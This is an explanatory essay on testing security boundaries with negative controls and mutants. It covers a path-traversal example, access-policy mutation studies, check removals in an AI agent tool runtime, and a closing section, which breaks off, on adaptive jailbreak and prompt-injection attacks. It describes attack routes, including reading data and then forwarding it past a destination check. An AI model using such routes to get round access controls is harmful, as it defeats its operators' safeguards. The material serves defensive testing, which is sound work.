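# Negative controls and mutant testing for security boundaries

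## What a passing security test leaves open

A security boundary separates what a user, program or AI agent may access from what it may not. For example, a file server may share one folder and no others, and an AI agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a command line or a mailbox) may be allowed to read a customer's record but not change it. Each boundary relies on at least one security control, which is a measure against some forbidden action. A check is the piece of code, policy rule or configuration that carries out a control at one particular point.

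Engineers test a security boundary in two ways. A permitted-use test, also called a positive or happy-path test, tries an allowed action and passes if the action succeeds. A refusal test, or negative test, tries a forbidden action and passes if the system refuses. A passing refusal test is harder to interpret, because the action can fail for many reasons unrelated to the check being tested. Negative controls, which come from the laboratory, and mutant testing, which comes from software testing, help to separate those reasons. The tester repeats the forbidden action on a copy of the system without the check and sees whether it now succeeds.

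### A document server

Suppose a server should serve files only from `/srv/docs/public`. When a visitor sends a file name, the server joins it to the folder's path, and a path check compares the result with the folder before the server opens anything. To test the boundary, a developer requests `../private/salaries.txt`. The two dots mean "one folder up", so the request points to a file outside the folder. The server answers "404 Not Found" both for forbidden requests and for missing files, a common practice that keeps outsiders from learning which files exist. The developer wrote the test to pass on a 404, and the server returns one, so the test passes.

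But the path check is wrong. It compares the raw text of the path without resolving the `..`, and `/srv/docs/public/../private/salaries.txt` begins with `/srv/docs/public/`, so the request passes the check. The server returns a 404 only because the file doesn't exist on the test machine, where nobody puts real salaries. On the production machine the file exists, and the same request returns it.

Suppose the developer finds the bug some other way and fixes it, so that the check resolves the dots in the path before comparing. The server now handles this case correctly, but the test is as bad as before, because the request would still end in a 404 if the path check were deleted.

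The same mistake can happen with real programs. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) describes a verifier, a program that inspects a bundle of evidence files and accepts or rejects it. The verifier should read only what is inside the bundle. An outside auditor replaced one file with a symbolic link (a pointer that the operating system follows as if it were the file) to a target elsewhere on the machine, and the verifier accepted the bundle. When Hill removed that target, the verifier rejected the same bundle for a missing file. Anyone who had tried the attack only on a machine without the target would have seen a rejection and could easily have concluded that the boundary had blocked the attack.

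### What a passing refusal test can mean

When a refusal test on the document server passes, there are at least five possible explanations.

- The check worked. It recognised the path as lying outside the folder and refused.
- The attack was never viable, meaning that it would have failed on this machine even with every barrier out of the way. The file may not exist. Or the test's own HTTP client may have collapsed the dots before sending the request, as many clients do, so that the server received something harmless.
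- Another layer stopped it. A layer is a separate barrier on the way to the same target. Here the operating system might deny the server's account any access to the private folder, whatever the path check does.
- The server refuses everything. A typing error in the configured folder name would make every path count as outside.
- The test program failed to start, and whoever wrote the test script counted any error as a refusal.

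Hill encountered the start-up failure while studying exactly this kind of error. A script ran the verifier on sixteen tampered bundles and reported that it had rejected all of them. In fact, every run had ended with exit code 127 because the verifier failed to start, so it never checked the bundles. Months later, the same script again reported sixteen failures, this time because of a wrong module path. Hill noticed only because a good bundle, run alongside the tampered ones, also failed.

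Adding a permitted-use test alongside the refusal test takes little effort and is worth doing. It exposes a server that refuses everything and, usually, a test program that never ran. It doesn't detect an attack that could not have worked, or one that the operating system blocked instead of the path check.

Hill uses the working label "vacuous pass" for the worst of these results, in which a tool reports a pass without having examined the thing it was meant to check. The sixteen tampered bundles are a plain example. The 404 for the missing salaries file is less obvious, because the server ran and received the request, but the test didn't show whether it would withhold a file that exists. A refusal by the operating system is different because a real protection blocked the access, but the developer is wrong about which one. That mistake matters if a colleague later loosens the file permissions,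 believing that the path check is enough to protect the files.

### Two meanings of "control"

Security engineers use "control" to mean a protective measure, such as a password rule or a path check, while laboratory scientists use it to mean a comparison run of an experiment under conditions where they already know what should happen. The safest convention is to use "control" alone only for the security measure and always include the adjective for the laboratory kind, as in "negative control".

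A negative control is a comparison run in which the effect under study should be absent, and a positive control is one in which it should appear if the equipment works. The same run can be either, depending on which effect is under study. Suppose a tester puts a dummy salaries file on the test machine, removes the path check and sends the forbidden request again. This run is a negative control for the refusal, which should not occur without the check. It is also a positive control for the attack, which should now succeed and so show that it was viable.

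The negative control is easy to confuse with the refusal test, which is commonly called a "negative test". The refusal test tries the forbidden action with the check in place, while the negative control tries it with the check removed.

### Assay sensitivity

The salaries test lacks what drug regulators call assay sensitivity. The standard text, FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. It is the American edition of the E10 guideline, which experts from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on in 2000 through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH).

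The need to confirm that a test can detect a difference is clearest when a company tests a new drug against an established one, hoping to show that the new drug is not appreciably worse. If patients in both groups do about equally well, that is evidence for the new drug only if the established drug worked in that particular trial, because two useless treatments would also have looked alike. When a trial sets out to find a difference but is too insensitive, it finds none, and the company cannot claim a benefit. But when the aim is to find no difference, insensitivity helps the company, and an ineffective drug can pass. Refusal tests have the same dangerous bias because they pass when nothing happens, so a test that is too insensitive to detect a failure passes every time.

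The FDA accepts indirect evidence of sensitivity in such trials if similar past trials regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, and the present trial followed their design closely and was run well. This evidence is often weaker than it sounds, because effective drugs for depression, anxiety, angina, seasonal allergies and some other conditions fail to beat placebo in some well-run trials. A similar argument in security is that an attack must work here because it worked on another server last year. It may, but the earlier success doesn't guarantee it. A comparison within the same trial is much better evidence, because a clear difference between the groups proves that the trial could detect one.

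In this analogy, the path check is the treatment, the refusal is the recovery, and the copy of the server without the check is the placebo group. Under the guideline, the groups should be alike in everything that could affect the outcome except the treatment, which is why the tester removes one check and changes nothing else. A placebo group can still receive other treatment. In what FDA calls add-on studies, both groups keep the standard therapy, and the trial measures what the new drug adds to it. Similarly, testing a server copy that lacks the path check but keeps its file permissions measures what the path check adds to the other layers, which may well be nothing.

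A trial needs many patients, random assignment and statistics because patients vary. The document server, however, always gives the same answer to the same request, so one run of each version can be enough.

### Where mutants come from

The other origin is in software testing. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton, and Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, also credits Lipton. The first journal papers came a few years later. Hamlet (1977), in *Testing Programs with the Aid of a Compiler*, proposed that programs include sample inputs and correct outputs for the compiler to check, so that maintenance errors would show up at once. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978), in *Hints on Test Data Selection*, reported that tests which uncover simple errors often uncover much more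 complex ones too. They named this the coupling effect, and it gives testers a reason to use small artificial faults.

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, give the logic in its cleanest form. No finite set of tests can prove an arbitrary program correct. They therefore assume that a competent programmer wrote it, so that either the program is right or some program close to it is, and they use tests to eliminate the alternatives. Let P be the program, f the function it should compute, D the set of test inputs and Φ the set of programs close to P. The tests are good enough if two conditions hold:

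- P(x) = f(x) for every x in D;
- every Q in Φ either computes the same function as P, or gives Q(x) ≠ P(x) for at least one x in D.

A mutant is a copy of the program with a deliberate fault, and a mutation operator is a rule for making mutants, such as "delete a refusal". The tests must first pass on the original program. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it, and otherwise it survives. Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave like the original on every input, so no test can kill them. Jia and Harman point out that no program can find all equivalent mutants. The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill.

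The document server's test needs to rule out the same server without its path check. On the bare test machine, both versions return 404, so the mutant survives. It is not an equivalent mutant, because on any machine with a readable salaries file it would return that file. Its survival shows that the test environment is poor, not that the check is useless.

### A line can run without a test depending on it

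Line coverage, the share of code lines that run during the tests, would not have helped here, though many teams would look at it first. One permitted-use test and the salaries request together run every line of the repaired path check, including the line that refuses, so coverage of the check is 100 percent. Deleting the check still breaks no test. Coverage records only that a line ran. Whether the line's result affects a test's outcome depends on the test's assertions, which compare what happened with what should have happened, and on the inputs and environment the tester chose.

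*Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a blockchain function that accepts deposits of at least 1 ether. One test tries to deposit 2 ether and another a tiny fraction of 1 ether. Together they cover every line, but both still pass if the minimum is changed to 2 ether. The firm also describes its audit of Arkis, a financial protocol, where no test failed when its engineers commented out a line that copied a value from a user's command. Investigating this led them to a high-severity flaw that attackers could have used to drain funds.

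*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) examined branch outcomes, the two ways that each yes-or-no decision in compiled code can go, in eleven open-source Java projects. For each outcome that the tests had exercised, the study's tool forced the decision the other way and reran the tests that had reached it. In 18 percent of cases, no test failed. Of 22 such cases that the study examined more closely, half needed a new input instead of a stronger assertion, and about a third left the program's results unchanged, so the 18 percent is not a count of weak assertions. The salaries test also needs a new input, because even a stricter assertion would be useless until somebody creates the file.

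An older and cruder experiment removes whole method bodies. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) found methods in all 21 of their Java projects that the tests ran but that could be emptied without any test failing. When they reviewed 101 of these methods with the developers, the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort of better tests. Skipping that effort is reasonable for a counter that nobody reads, but it would be hard to justify for a refusal at a security boundary. Such a refusal exists for rare, hostile inputs, and ordinary use gives no sign when it is missing.

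Hill's verifier had 112 statements that each recorded a reason for rejecting a bundle, and a suite of 114 tests that ran its code extensively. Hill disabled the statements one at a time, and for 75 of them, about two thirds, every test still passed. Some of the 75 may have been redundant or impossible to reach, and this is one author's measurement of his own system, so the proportion should not be generalized to other software.

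A failing test is not conclusive either. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026), an analysis of unit tests written by language models, notes that a kill can be incidental. Suppose deleting the path check makes the document server crash on the forbidden request and return a 500 error. The test expected a 404, so it fails and the mutant counts as killed, even though the server disclosed no salaries. A better test puts a recognisable dummy file outside the folder and checks the reply for its contents.

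### Four views of how to test a boundary

People who agree on all this still disagree about the remedy. Some hold that a control is tested only when removing it makes a test fail, so permitted and forbidden actions must both be run with and without the check. Others argue that any fixed list of forbidden actions becomes outdated, and that only an attacker who adapts to the defence can test a boundary. Advocates of formal methods would rather prove that every request goes through a check, although a proof can also hold vacuously if it covers no real requests. Still others distrust the focus on single checks and want systems in which no single control decides the outcome.

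## The view that a control is tested only when its removal makes a test fail

Some testers hold that a control counts as tested only when removing it makes at least one test fail. Their reasoning starts from what a pass is worth as evidence. A pass can change a reasonable person's belief that the check is in place only if

P(pass | check present) ≠ P(pass | check absent).

For the salaries request on the bare test machine, both probabilities are 1.

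A more practical reason for this view is maintenance. Somebody merges two functions, upgrades a library or deletes a line that looks redundant, and the system stops refusing something it should refuse. Legitimate users don't complain, but if a test depends on that refusal, the build fails the same day. The tester needs a clear idea of what the system should forbid, but doesn't need to be skilled at attacks, and a build server can repeat the whole process after each change.

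A test should fail when a control is removed, but this is only a minimum standard. A control that meets it may still be a bad one, as the document server example will show.

### Four runs

The method tries one permitted action and one forbidden action on each of two versions of the system, which makes four runs. One version is intact, and the other is a one-factor mutant, a copy that differs from the intact system in only one check.

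| Version | Action | Expected result | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Permitted | Succeeds | The system refuses everything, or the test program never ran |
| Intact | Forbidden | Refused | The boundary is open to this action |
| Mutant | Permitted | Succeeds | Removing the check broke the copy |
| Mutant | Forbidden | Succeeds | The attack could never have worked here, or something else stops it |

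The fourth run is the negative control. If all four runs come out as expected, the check is load-bearing for this action, meaning that removing only the check lets the action succeed. The same check can be load-bearing for one forbidden action and irrelevant to another.

Unexpected results on the intact system need explaining first, because the mutant's results mean little until the intact system works as expected. If the intact system allows the forbidden action, the tester has either found a hole or misread a policy that allows the action. If it refuses the permitted action, either the set-up is faulty or the check is too strict, and trying the same action on the mutant usually shows which. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) describes an overly strict check in an experiment on runtimes, the programs that pass an AI agent's requests on to its tools. One configuration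 let only a note's owner read it, so it refused a user who had valid permission to read someone else's note. Removing the ownership check let all the legitimate tasks succeed but also let through three more attacks that it had been blocking. If the intact system both refuses the permitted action and allows the forbidden one, someone has probably reversed a condition or swapped the two tests.

Once both tests pass on the intact system, the mutant can produce four combinations.

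| Permitted action on the mutant | Forbidden action on the mutant | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The check is load-bearing for this action |
| Succeeds | Refused | The mutant survives, for one of several reasons set out below |
| Fails | Fails | The edit probably broke the copy, so the result is inconclusive |
| Fails | Succeeds | The edit reversed the check or changed something else as well |

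Removing a check commonly breaks the copy, because checks often do other work too. The document server's path check, for example, may also produce the resolved path that the server opens. If the tester deletes the whole function, the server can't open anything, and both actions fail. Deleting only the refusal leaves the rest of the server working.

### The document server again

To run the method on the document server, the developer first creates a dummy file at `/srv/docs/private/salaries.txt`, containing a phrase that appears nowhere else, and makes it readable to the server's account. This keeps the operating system's file permissions from blocking the request in either version, so the comparison tests only the path check. The forbidden request is `../private/salaries.txt`, sent with a client that leaves the `..` in place. For the permitted request, `reports/../handbook.txt` is better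 than `handbook.txt` because it contains `..` but still leads to a file inside the folder, so it would expose a check that refuses every path containing `..`.

Suppose the repaired check works like this:

```
path = resolve("/srv/docs/public/" + name)
if not path.starts_with("/srv/docs/public"):
    return 404
return open(path)
```

The mutant is the same program without the second and third lines. The intact server returns the handbook and withholds the salaries. The mutant returns both, and the dummy phrase appears in its reply. All four runs came out as expected, and they show that the path check prevents the server from returning the salaries.

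The check is still wrong. The machine might also have a folder called `/srv/docs/public-drafts` for documents not yet approved. A request for `../public-drafts/merger.txt` would resolve to `/srv/docs/public-drafts/merger.txt`, which begins with `/srv/docs/public`, so the check would accept it and the server would send the file. The check should compare the path with `/srv/docs/public/`, including the final slash.

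Deleting the check and seeing a test fail proves only that the check stops at least one forbidden action. A smaller mutation reveals more. If the mutant is the correct version without its final slash, the salaries test still passes, because `/srv/docs/private` doesn't begin with the prefix, with or without the slash. A developer who looks for a request that would kill this surviving mutant will fairly quickly think of one for a sibling folder.

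The developer in the example has only the faulty version to start from, but this doesn't matter much. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, point out that if one version is a mutant of another, the second is also a mutant of the first. A tool that adds the slash to the faulty check therefore produces the correct version as a mutant. The same request as before distinguishes the two versions, and the developer only has to decide which of the two answers the server should give.

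### The procedure

In practice the method takes eight steps.

1. List the checks between the outside and the protected thing, and write beside each one a forbidden action that it should stop. For the document server, the list might contain the login, the path check and the file permissions. If nobody can name an action for some check, that is worth knowing already.
2. Write a permitted-use test and a refusal test for each check. The forbidden action should break the one rule that the check enforces and satisfy all the others, so that nothing else has a reason to refuse it.
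3. Run both tests on the unmodified system, and then on an unmodified copy.
4. Change one check in a disposable copy.
5. Confirm that the copy runs and that requests can reach the altered line. The permitted-use test covers the first part. A temporary log message at the altered line covers the second.
6. Rerun both tests on the copy with the same data, account and client.
7. Compare the actual effect and the reason for the refusal with what they should be, instead of looking only at an error code.
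8. Count timeouts, crashes and failed set-ups as inconclusive.

The third step includes an unmodified copy because copying a system can change its behaviour, for instance if a configuration file is left behind. Liu drew no conclusions from the altered copies until an unaltered one had reproduced the original's results. Liu's script searched for the exact text of each passage to be changed, recorded a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) before and after the edit, and abandoned the variant if the text didn't match. Liu's runtime also has no public option for switching these checks off. That seems wise, because an option that exists for tests can end up switched on in production.

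The fifth step catches simple but common mistakes. A tester can easily edit a source file and then test an older compiled version, or edit a configuration file that the server no longer reads. In both cases the tests run against the original system, so the mutant appears to survive every test.

A test of reading can check the reply for the dummy phrase, but a test of writing has to check what the system stored or sent. Liu's simulated tools kept a ledger of every write and delivery, with its destination and full content. A scoring program could use the ledger to distinguish a write to the wrong place from an empty write, and a first write from a replay.

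A test needs a separate record of why a request was refused. A 404 from the document server can mean several things, so the test should also check the server's log for an entry from the path check. But a missing log entry doesn't mean that the attack worked. In one of Liu's configurations, an agent asked for data through a revoked handle (a handle is a reference that stands in for the data). It received nothing, and the system left no adequate record of why. A scoring rule that required a logged denial would have counted this as a successful attack. Liu scored effects and records separately, which is probably the best general practice, because the effect determines whether the attack succeeded and the record helps to show which check stopped it.

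The eighth step is the most tempting to skip, because a run that produced nothing looks like a refusal. Another of Liu's configurations simulated an operator who declined every approval request. One attack was a replay, in which the attacker reuses an approval that the system has already consumed. Since the operator had approved nothing, there was nothing to replay, so Liu recorded the run as inconclusive even though no harmful write had taken place.

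### Rules for making mutants

Deleting a refusal is the obvious mutation operator for a security boundary. Four others are also useful, and all five work on program code, access policies and configuration files.

| Operator | In code | In an access policy | In configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Remove the refusal after the path comparison | Remove a rule that denies | Remove the setting that requires a login |
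| Negate | Refuse paths inside the folder and serve those outside | Turn "deny" into "permit" | Turn "block these addresses" into "allow these addresses" |
| Shift a limit | Accept a token at the moment it expires | Raise the largest payment a clerk may approve by one unit | Allow one more login attempt |
| Widen a rule | Compare with `/srv/docs` instead of `/srv/docs/public` | Let a rule for managers apply to all staff | Share the parent folder |
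| Change a default | Continue when the comparison raises an error | Permit requests that no rule mentions | Create new folders as public |

The tests needed to kill a mutant depend on the operator that produced it. Negation is the easiest to catch. A server that refuses everything inside its folder fails the permitted-use test, so the mutant is killed even if the suite has no refusal test. Deleting a refusal doesn't affect permitted use, so only a refusal test can kill that mutant. A tester should therefore record which test killed a mutant as well as whether one did. Shifted limits and slightly widened rules are harder still to catch, because a test must attempt a forbidden action just beyond the limit, like the request for the sibling folder.

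In 2007, Martin and Xie, in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies*, defined eleven mutation operators for XACML, a standard language in which organisations write access rules separately from the programs that enforce them. An XACML rule has a target, which picks out the requests it applies to, an optional condition, and an effect, either "permit" or "deny". Rules are grouped into policies, and policies can be grouped into policy sets. Six of the operators make the target of a rule, policy or policy set always match or never match. Two make a rule's condition always true or always false. One flips a rule's effect. The other two change the combining algorithms, which settle the outcome when several rules or policies apply to the same request and disagree.

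A wrong combining algorithm can make all of a policy's denials ineffective. In one of Martin and Xie's examples, the first rule denies certain requests and the last rule permits everything. The denials work because the algorithm uses the first rule that applies. If someone changes the algorithm to one in which any "permit" overrides a denial, the policy permits every request, because the last rule always applies.

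Martin and Xie counted a mutant as killed if its response to a request differed from the original policy's. They tried three sets of requests on 906 mutants of 11 policies. Fifty random requests per policy killed 47 percent of the mutants on average. A smaller selection from those fifty, chosen to exercise the same parts of the policy, killed 38 percent. A third set, which a tool built by analysing the effects of changes to the policy, killed 59 percent, even though it exercised 99 percent of the rules on average. For one policy, codeD, the random requests exercised every rule but killed only 65 of the 148 mutants.

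Kill rates also varied widely by operator. Martin and Xie report at least 90 percent for flipped effects and under 11 percent for changed combining algorithms. They suggest that the latter mutants may be hard to kill, or that many may be equivalent to the original, since the algorithm makes no difference when rules never conflict. Their analysis tool flagged less than 1 percent of all mutants as possibly equivalent, but it couldn't handle some combining algorithms, so the question stayed open.

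Martin and Xie's definition of a killed mutant is too generous for security work. The sample policy that Xu and colleagues use as a running example covers two departments and uses the algorithm in which any "permit" wins. Four of its six rules permit access for directors and deputy directors, and one of the other two denies access to guests and part-timers who are off campus. Suppose a tester deletes that denial, and an off-campus guest who is neither a director nor a deputy sends a request. The answer changes from "deny" to "not applicable", so the mutant counts as killed. But under this algorithm, deleting a denial can never turn an answer into "permit", because a denial takes effect only when nothing permits the request. Whether the guest gets in depends on how the program that consulted the policy treats "not applicable". The denial is needed only if that program lets such requests through,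 and the tester has to run the program to find out.

Newer policy languages need more mutation operators. *Mutation Analysis of NGAC Policies* (Chen, Dubrovenski and Xu, 2021) defines 40 for the Next Generation Access Control standard, in which a policy can change while the system is running. These policies contain permissions, prohibitions and obligations. An obligation changes the permissions after some event, such as the submission of a grant proposal. Removing a prohibition or adding an access right gives a simple mutant. A mutated obligation is harder to test because it has no effect until its event occurs, and even an invalid edit goes unnoticed until then. The tests therefore have to be sequences of requests that bring the system into the right state. For one web application with 19 obligations, Chen and colleagues wrote eight such tests by hand, totalling 764 lines of code.

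A mutation score is a poor summary of a security boundary in any programming language, because it gives a deleted login check the same weight as an off-by-one limit. A team with a score of 85 percent would first want to know which of those two mutants survived the tests.

### Which mutants to admit

A surviving mutant says something about the tests only if a test could have killed it. One way to make sure is to examine the mutants before the tests ever run. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, did this for hardware. They wanted to measure how well AI-generated test plans detect security faults in chip designs, which engineers write as code long before anyone makes a chip. For each of 31 designs they wrote four mutants, with faults such as a missing authorisation, an insecure state after a reset, a shifted boundary or a leak through the debugging port. They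 admitted a mutant only if it passed seven gates:

1. It compiles with the fixed set of tools.
2. It has exactly the same external connections as the original design.
3. Standard tools can turn both the original and the mutant into circuits.
4. A legal sequence of inputs triggers the fault and makes the difference visible from outside.
5. A formal analysis confirms that the mutant isn't equivalent to the original.
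6. Replaying the input sequence from the fourth gate on the trusted test equipment shows the difference again.
7. A formal analysis confirms that the design's four mutants all differ from one another.

Most of this carries over to ordinary software. The mutant should build and start, accept the same kinds of request as the original, and give a visibly different answer to at least one request that an attacker could really send. Once a tester has such a request, they don't need a formal analysis of equivalence, because a single differing answer proves that the two versions aren't equivalent.

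The gates make surviving mutants much more informative. Each mutant has a known input sequence that exposes it, so a survivor can't be dismissed as equivalent or unreachable. Xiao and colleagues ran a simple, non-AI generator of test inputs against all 124 mutants. It killed 36 when each test could last 32 steps, 75 at 64 steps and 78 at 128. Longer runs of generic input had nearly stopped helping, and the remaining 46 faults needed inputs or comparisons aimed at them. Xiao and colleagues wrote the mutants themselves, and they say that killing one doesn't establish that it corresponds to a practical exploit.

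A faulty test process can give misleading results even when the mutants are good. When Xiao and colleagues tried the AI-generated plans, the model provider accepted 1,857 of 1,860 requests, but only nine of the resulting plans satisfied the rules of the program meant to run them. The instructions to the models had left out a rule about resets that the program enforced. If the researchers had counted the rejected plans as having missed the faults, they would mostly have measured the effect of their own omission. They published the run as an incident and made no claim about the quality of the plans.

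### Why a mutant survives

A survivor may point to a useless check, but more often the test is at fault. Xu and colleagues use three conditions for a kill, which come from earlier work on program testing. Let P be the original policy, P′ the mutant, q a request and d the final decision. To get d(P, q) ≠ d(P′, q), the request must reach the changed part (reachability), the changed part must give a different result from the original part (necessity), and that difference must carry through to the final decision (propagation). The test must then notice the difference, and the change must really be in the version that runs. On the document server, with the path check deleted, a mutant can survive for any of these reasons:

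- The request never gets as far as the check, for example because the test account isn't logged in and the server turns it away earlier.
- The request gets there but gives the check nothing to object to, because the client has already collapsed the dots.
- The missing check makes a difference, but something later cancels it out. The file may not exist, or another layer may block the access.
- The server discloses the file, and the test doesn't look for the dummy phrase.
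- The tester edited a file that the running server doesn't use.
- No request could ever make a difference, so the mutant is equivalent.

Most of these can be fixed by changing the test or its environment, but two concern the system. If another layer blocks the access, the check is an overlapping protection, and people disagree about whether a tester should mind. If the mutant is equivalent, the check may be redundant. Martin and Xie found a clear case in a policy set for Fedora, a program that manages digital archives. Two of its policies were identical and contained one rule each, so removing that rule from one of them changed no decision.

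Telling an equivalent mutant from one that merely needs a better test can take hours. This is easier for access policies than for programs in general, because XACML has no loops. Xu and colleagues turn the three conditions into constraints and pass them to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy them all. Any solution is a request that distinguishes the original policy from the mutant, and if no solution exists, the mutant is equivalent. This guarantee depends on the solver being able to handle the constraints completely. Xu and colleagues report that their generated requests killed every non-equivalent mutant in all the policies they studied, while one of the strictest coverage-based methods left half of the mutants alive in some of those policies.

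A person still has to specify the correct answer to each generated request. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers who believe a policy is correct can save its current answers as the expected ones. This helps them spot later changes, but it would also save any existing mistake. On the document server, saving the answer for the sibling folder would have made disclosing the unapproved drafts the expected result.

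Surviving mutants can also reveal missing tests of permitted use. Martin, Xie and Hu, in *Assessing Quality of Policy Properties in Verification of Access Control Policies*, give a small example about university grades. One rule lets teaching staff view and assign grades, and another lets students receive them. Martin and colleagues started with three required properties: students can't assign grades, teaching staff can, and nobody can both assign and receive them. They then changed each rule from "permit" to "deny", one at a time. The first mutant violated the property about teaching staff. The second satisfied all three properties even though it stopped students from receiving their grades, a fault that no refusal test would have found. The researchers therefore added a fourth property, that students can receive grades.

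### Sixteen removals in an agent runtime

Liu's experiment applied the method to a whole set of checks. Liu works at SymbolicLight Research, which publishes the runtime that the experiment tested. The runtime handles requests that an agent makes under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to tools. It checks, among other things, that the caller holds a grant, a recorded permission for a particular action on a particular resource. For some actions it also requires approval. The server then gives the agent's side a string of data to return with the answer, and checks that the string is unaltered, belongs to this caller and this request, hasn't expired and hasn't been used before.

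The test corpus had 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. On a baseline without any authorisation, all 18 attacks succeeded, so each was a working attack. The intact runtime stopped all 18 and completed all 25 workflows. Liu then made 16 copies, removed one check from each, and ran all 43 cases on every copy, for a total of 688 runs. General mutation testing of a large program can need far more runs, but a boundary has relatively few checks.

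Liu also wrote witnesses, which are test inputs whose outcome changes when one particular check is removed. Each witness violates one rule and respects all the others. To isolate the check on a handle's lifetime, for instance, Liu had the handle's owner use it after it expired, so that the ownership check would not reject it.

| Removed check | Attacks that newly succeeded | Witnesses that changed |
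|---|---|---|
| Caller holds a matching grant | 6 | 10 |
| Caller owns the handle | 2 | 1 |
| Handle is still valid | 1 | 2 |
| Destination accepts this category of data | 1 | 0 |
| Client has completed the older start-up exchange | 2 | 0 |
| Catalogue lists only authorised tools | 2 | 0 |
| Message headers agree with the message body | 2 | 0 |
| Approval string belongs to this caller | 1 | 0 |
| Approval string is unused | 1 | 1 |
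| Runtime works out the real resource itself | 0 | 1 |
| Action has approval | 0 | 1 |
| Protocol version is right | 0 | 1 |
| Approval string is unaltered | 0 | 1 |
| Approval string matches this request | 0 | 1 |
| Approval string hasn't expired | 0 | 1 |
| Runtime keeps an audit log | 0 | 0 |

Removing the grant check had by far the largest effect, allowing six more attacks to succeed. Nine of the sixteen removals let at least one attack through. The other seven let none through, so someone who looked only at the attacks might have concluded that almost half of the checks were useless.

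That would have been wrong, because a witness changed for six of those seven removals. One of the six involved a hint that a caller can include about the requested resource. The intact runtime ignores this hint and determines independently which resource the tool will open. When Liu gave the hint priority, a caller with permission for one resource could read another. The 18 attacks hadn't distinguished between the two versions.

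Removing the approval check produced messier results. Three attack runs were inconclusive because those attacks first need the server to issue a request for approval, and the altered copy never did. One legitimate workflow also failed to complete. But the witness was clear, since a write that should have waited for approval went ahead without it.

The seventh removal was the audit log. A log doesn't block anything, so removing it can't let an attack through, but it did eliminate the evidence Liu looked for when scoring records separately. This mutant would have survived a test suite that checked only for harmful effects, and a team that relies on its logs to investigate incidents would have been left with an untested control.

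The experiment is a convincing demonstration of the method, but the proportions probably mean little for other systems. Liu chose the attacks, the removals and the witnesses, and wrote the witnesses to expose particular checks, so it's unsurprising that most of them did. The corpus was also scripted. A program sent each forbidden request directly, so the results didn't depend on whether a language model would have tried it. Liu has released the scores and file hashes but not the complete edits, so it would be hard for outsiders to repeat the removals exactly.

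The experiment also includes a real case like the sibling folder. When an agent moves data through the runtime's own transfer function, the runtime checks whether the destination accepts personal data. Removing this check let one more attack through, so the check is needed to block that attack. But an agent with permission to read the data can read the full text first and then send it to an authorised destination as an ordinary argument, where the check doesn't apply. Liu tested this route separately and found that the intact runtime wrote the data to a destination that the check would have refused. None of the sixteen removals could have revealed this, because that route had no such check to remove.

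## The view that only an attacker who adapts can test a boundary

An attacker would look for the unguarded route in Liu's runtime after the transfer function blocked a request. Many researchers who attack machine-learning systems conclude that a fixed list of forbidden actions can't test a boundary, however carefully the tester removes checks around it. The list contains only the actions its author thought of, while a real attacker comes later, studies the defence and changes approach after each failure.

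### The case for adaptive attacks

In security the worst input matters more than the typical one, and ordinary testing is bad at finding it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing the failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker searches for the failure deliberately and may find it quickly.

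Let s(a, D) be the rate at which attack a succeeds against a system with defence D, and let A(B) be all the attacks that someone with budget B could devise. The attacker's best result is

max s(a, D) over all a in A(B).

A fixed list contains only a few members of A(B), so the highest success rate on the list is a lower bound on the maximum over A(B). Developers also tune their defences against the attacks they know, which lowers the rates on the list but may leave the maximum unchanged. Carlini and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except easily replaced secrets such as keys. They want its designers to think of every attack that might work and show that each one fails. They see very little value in testing a defence with attacks that ignore it.

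This advice came out of a series of failures in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reported ways around seven of nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got around thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

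The best recent evidence comes from language models, where *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tests twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce something its developer forbids, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in material the model will read, such as an email. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted general search methods to each defence and also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve. For two defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Automated attacks did better than Tramèr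 and colleagues had expected, but people did better still. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

These results greatly weaken fixed attack lists as evidence of security. They need no negative control, because an attack that succeeds was viable. A scoring error could still produce a false success, but Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. However, all twelve defences relied on a trained model to recognise or resist hostile text, and nobody can fully predict how such a model will react to new wording. A path check, by contrast, compares two strings. Attackers who adapt break ordinary software too, but the percentages for language models don't show how often.

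### Attribution and strength

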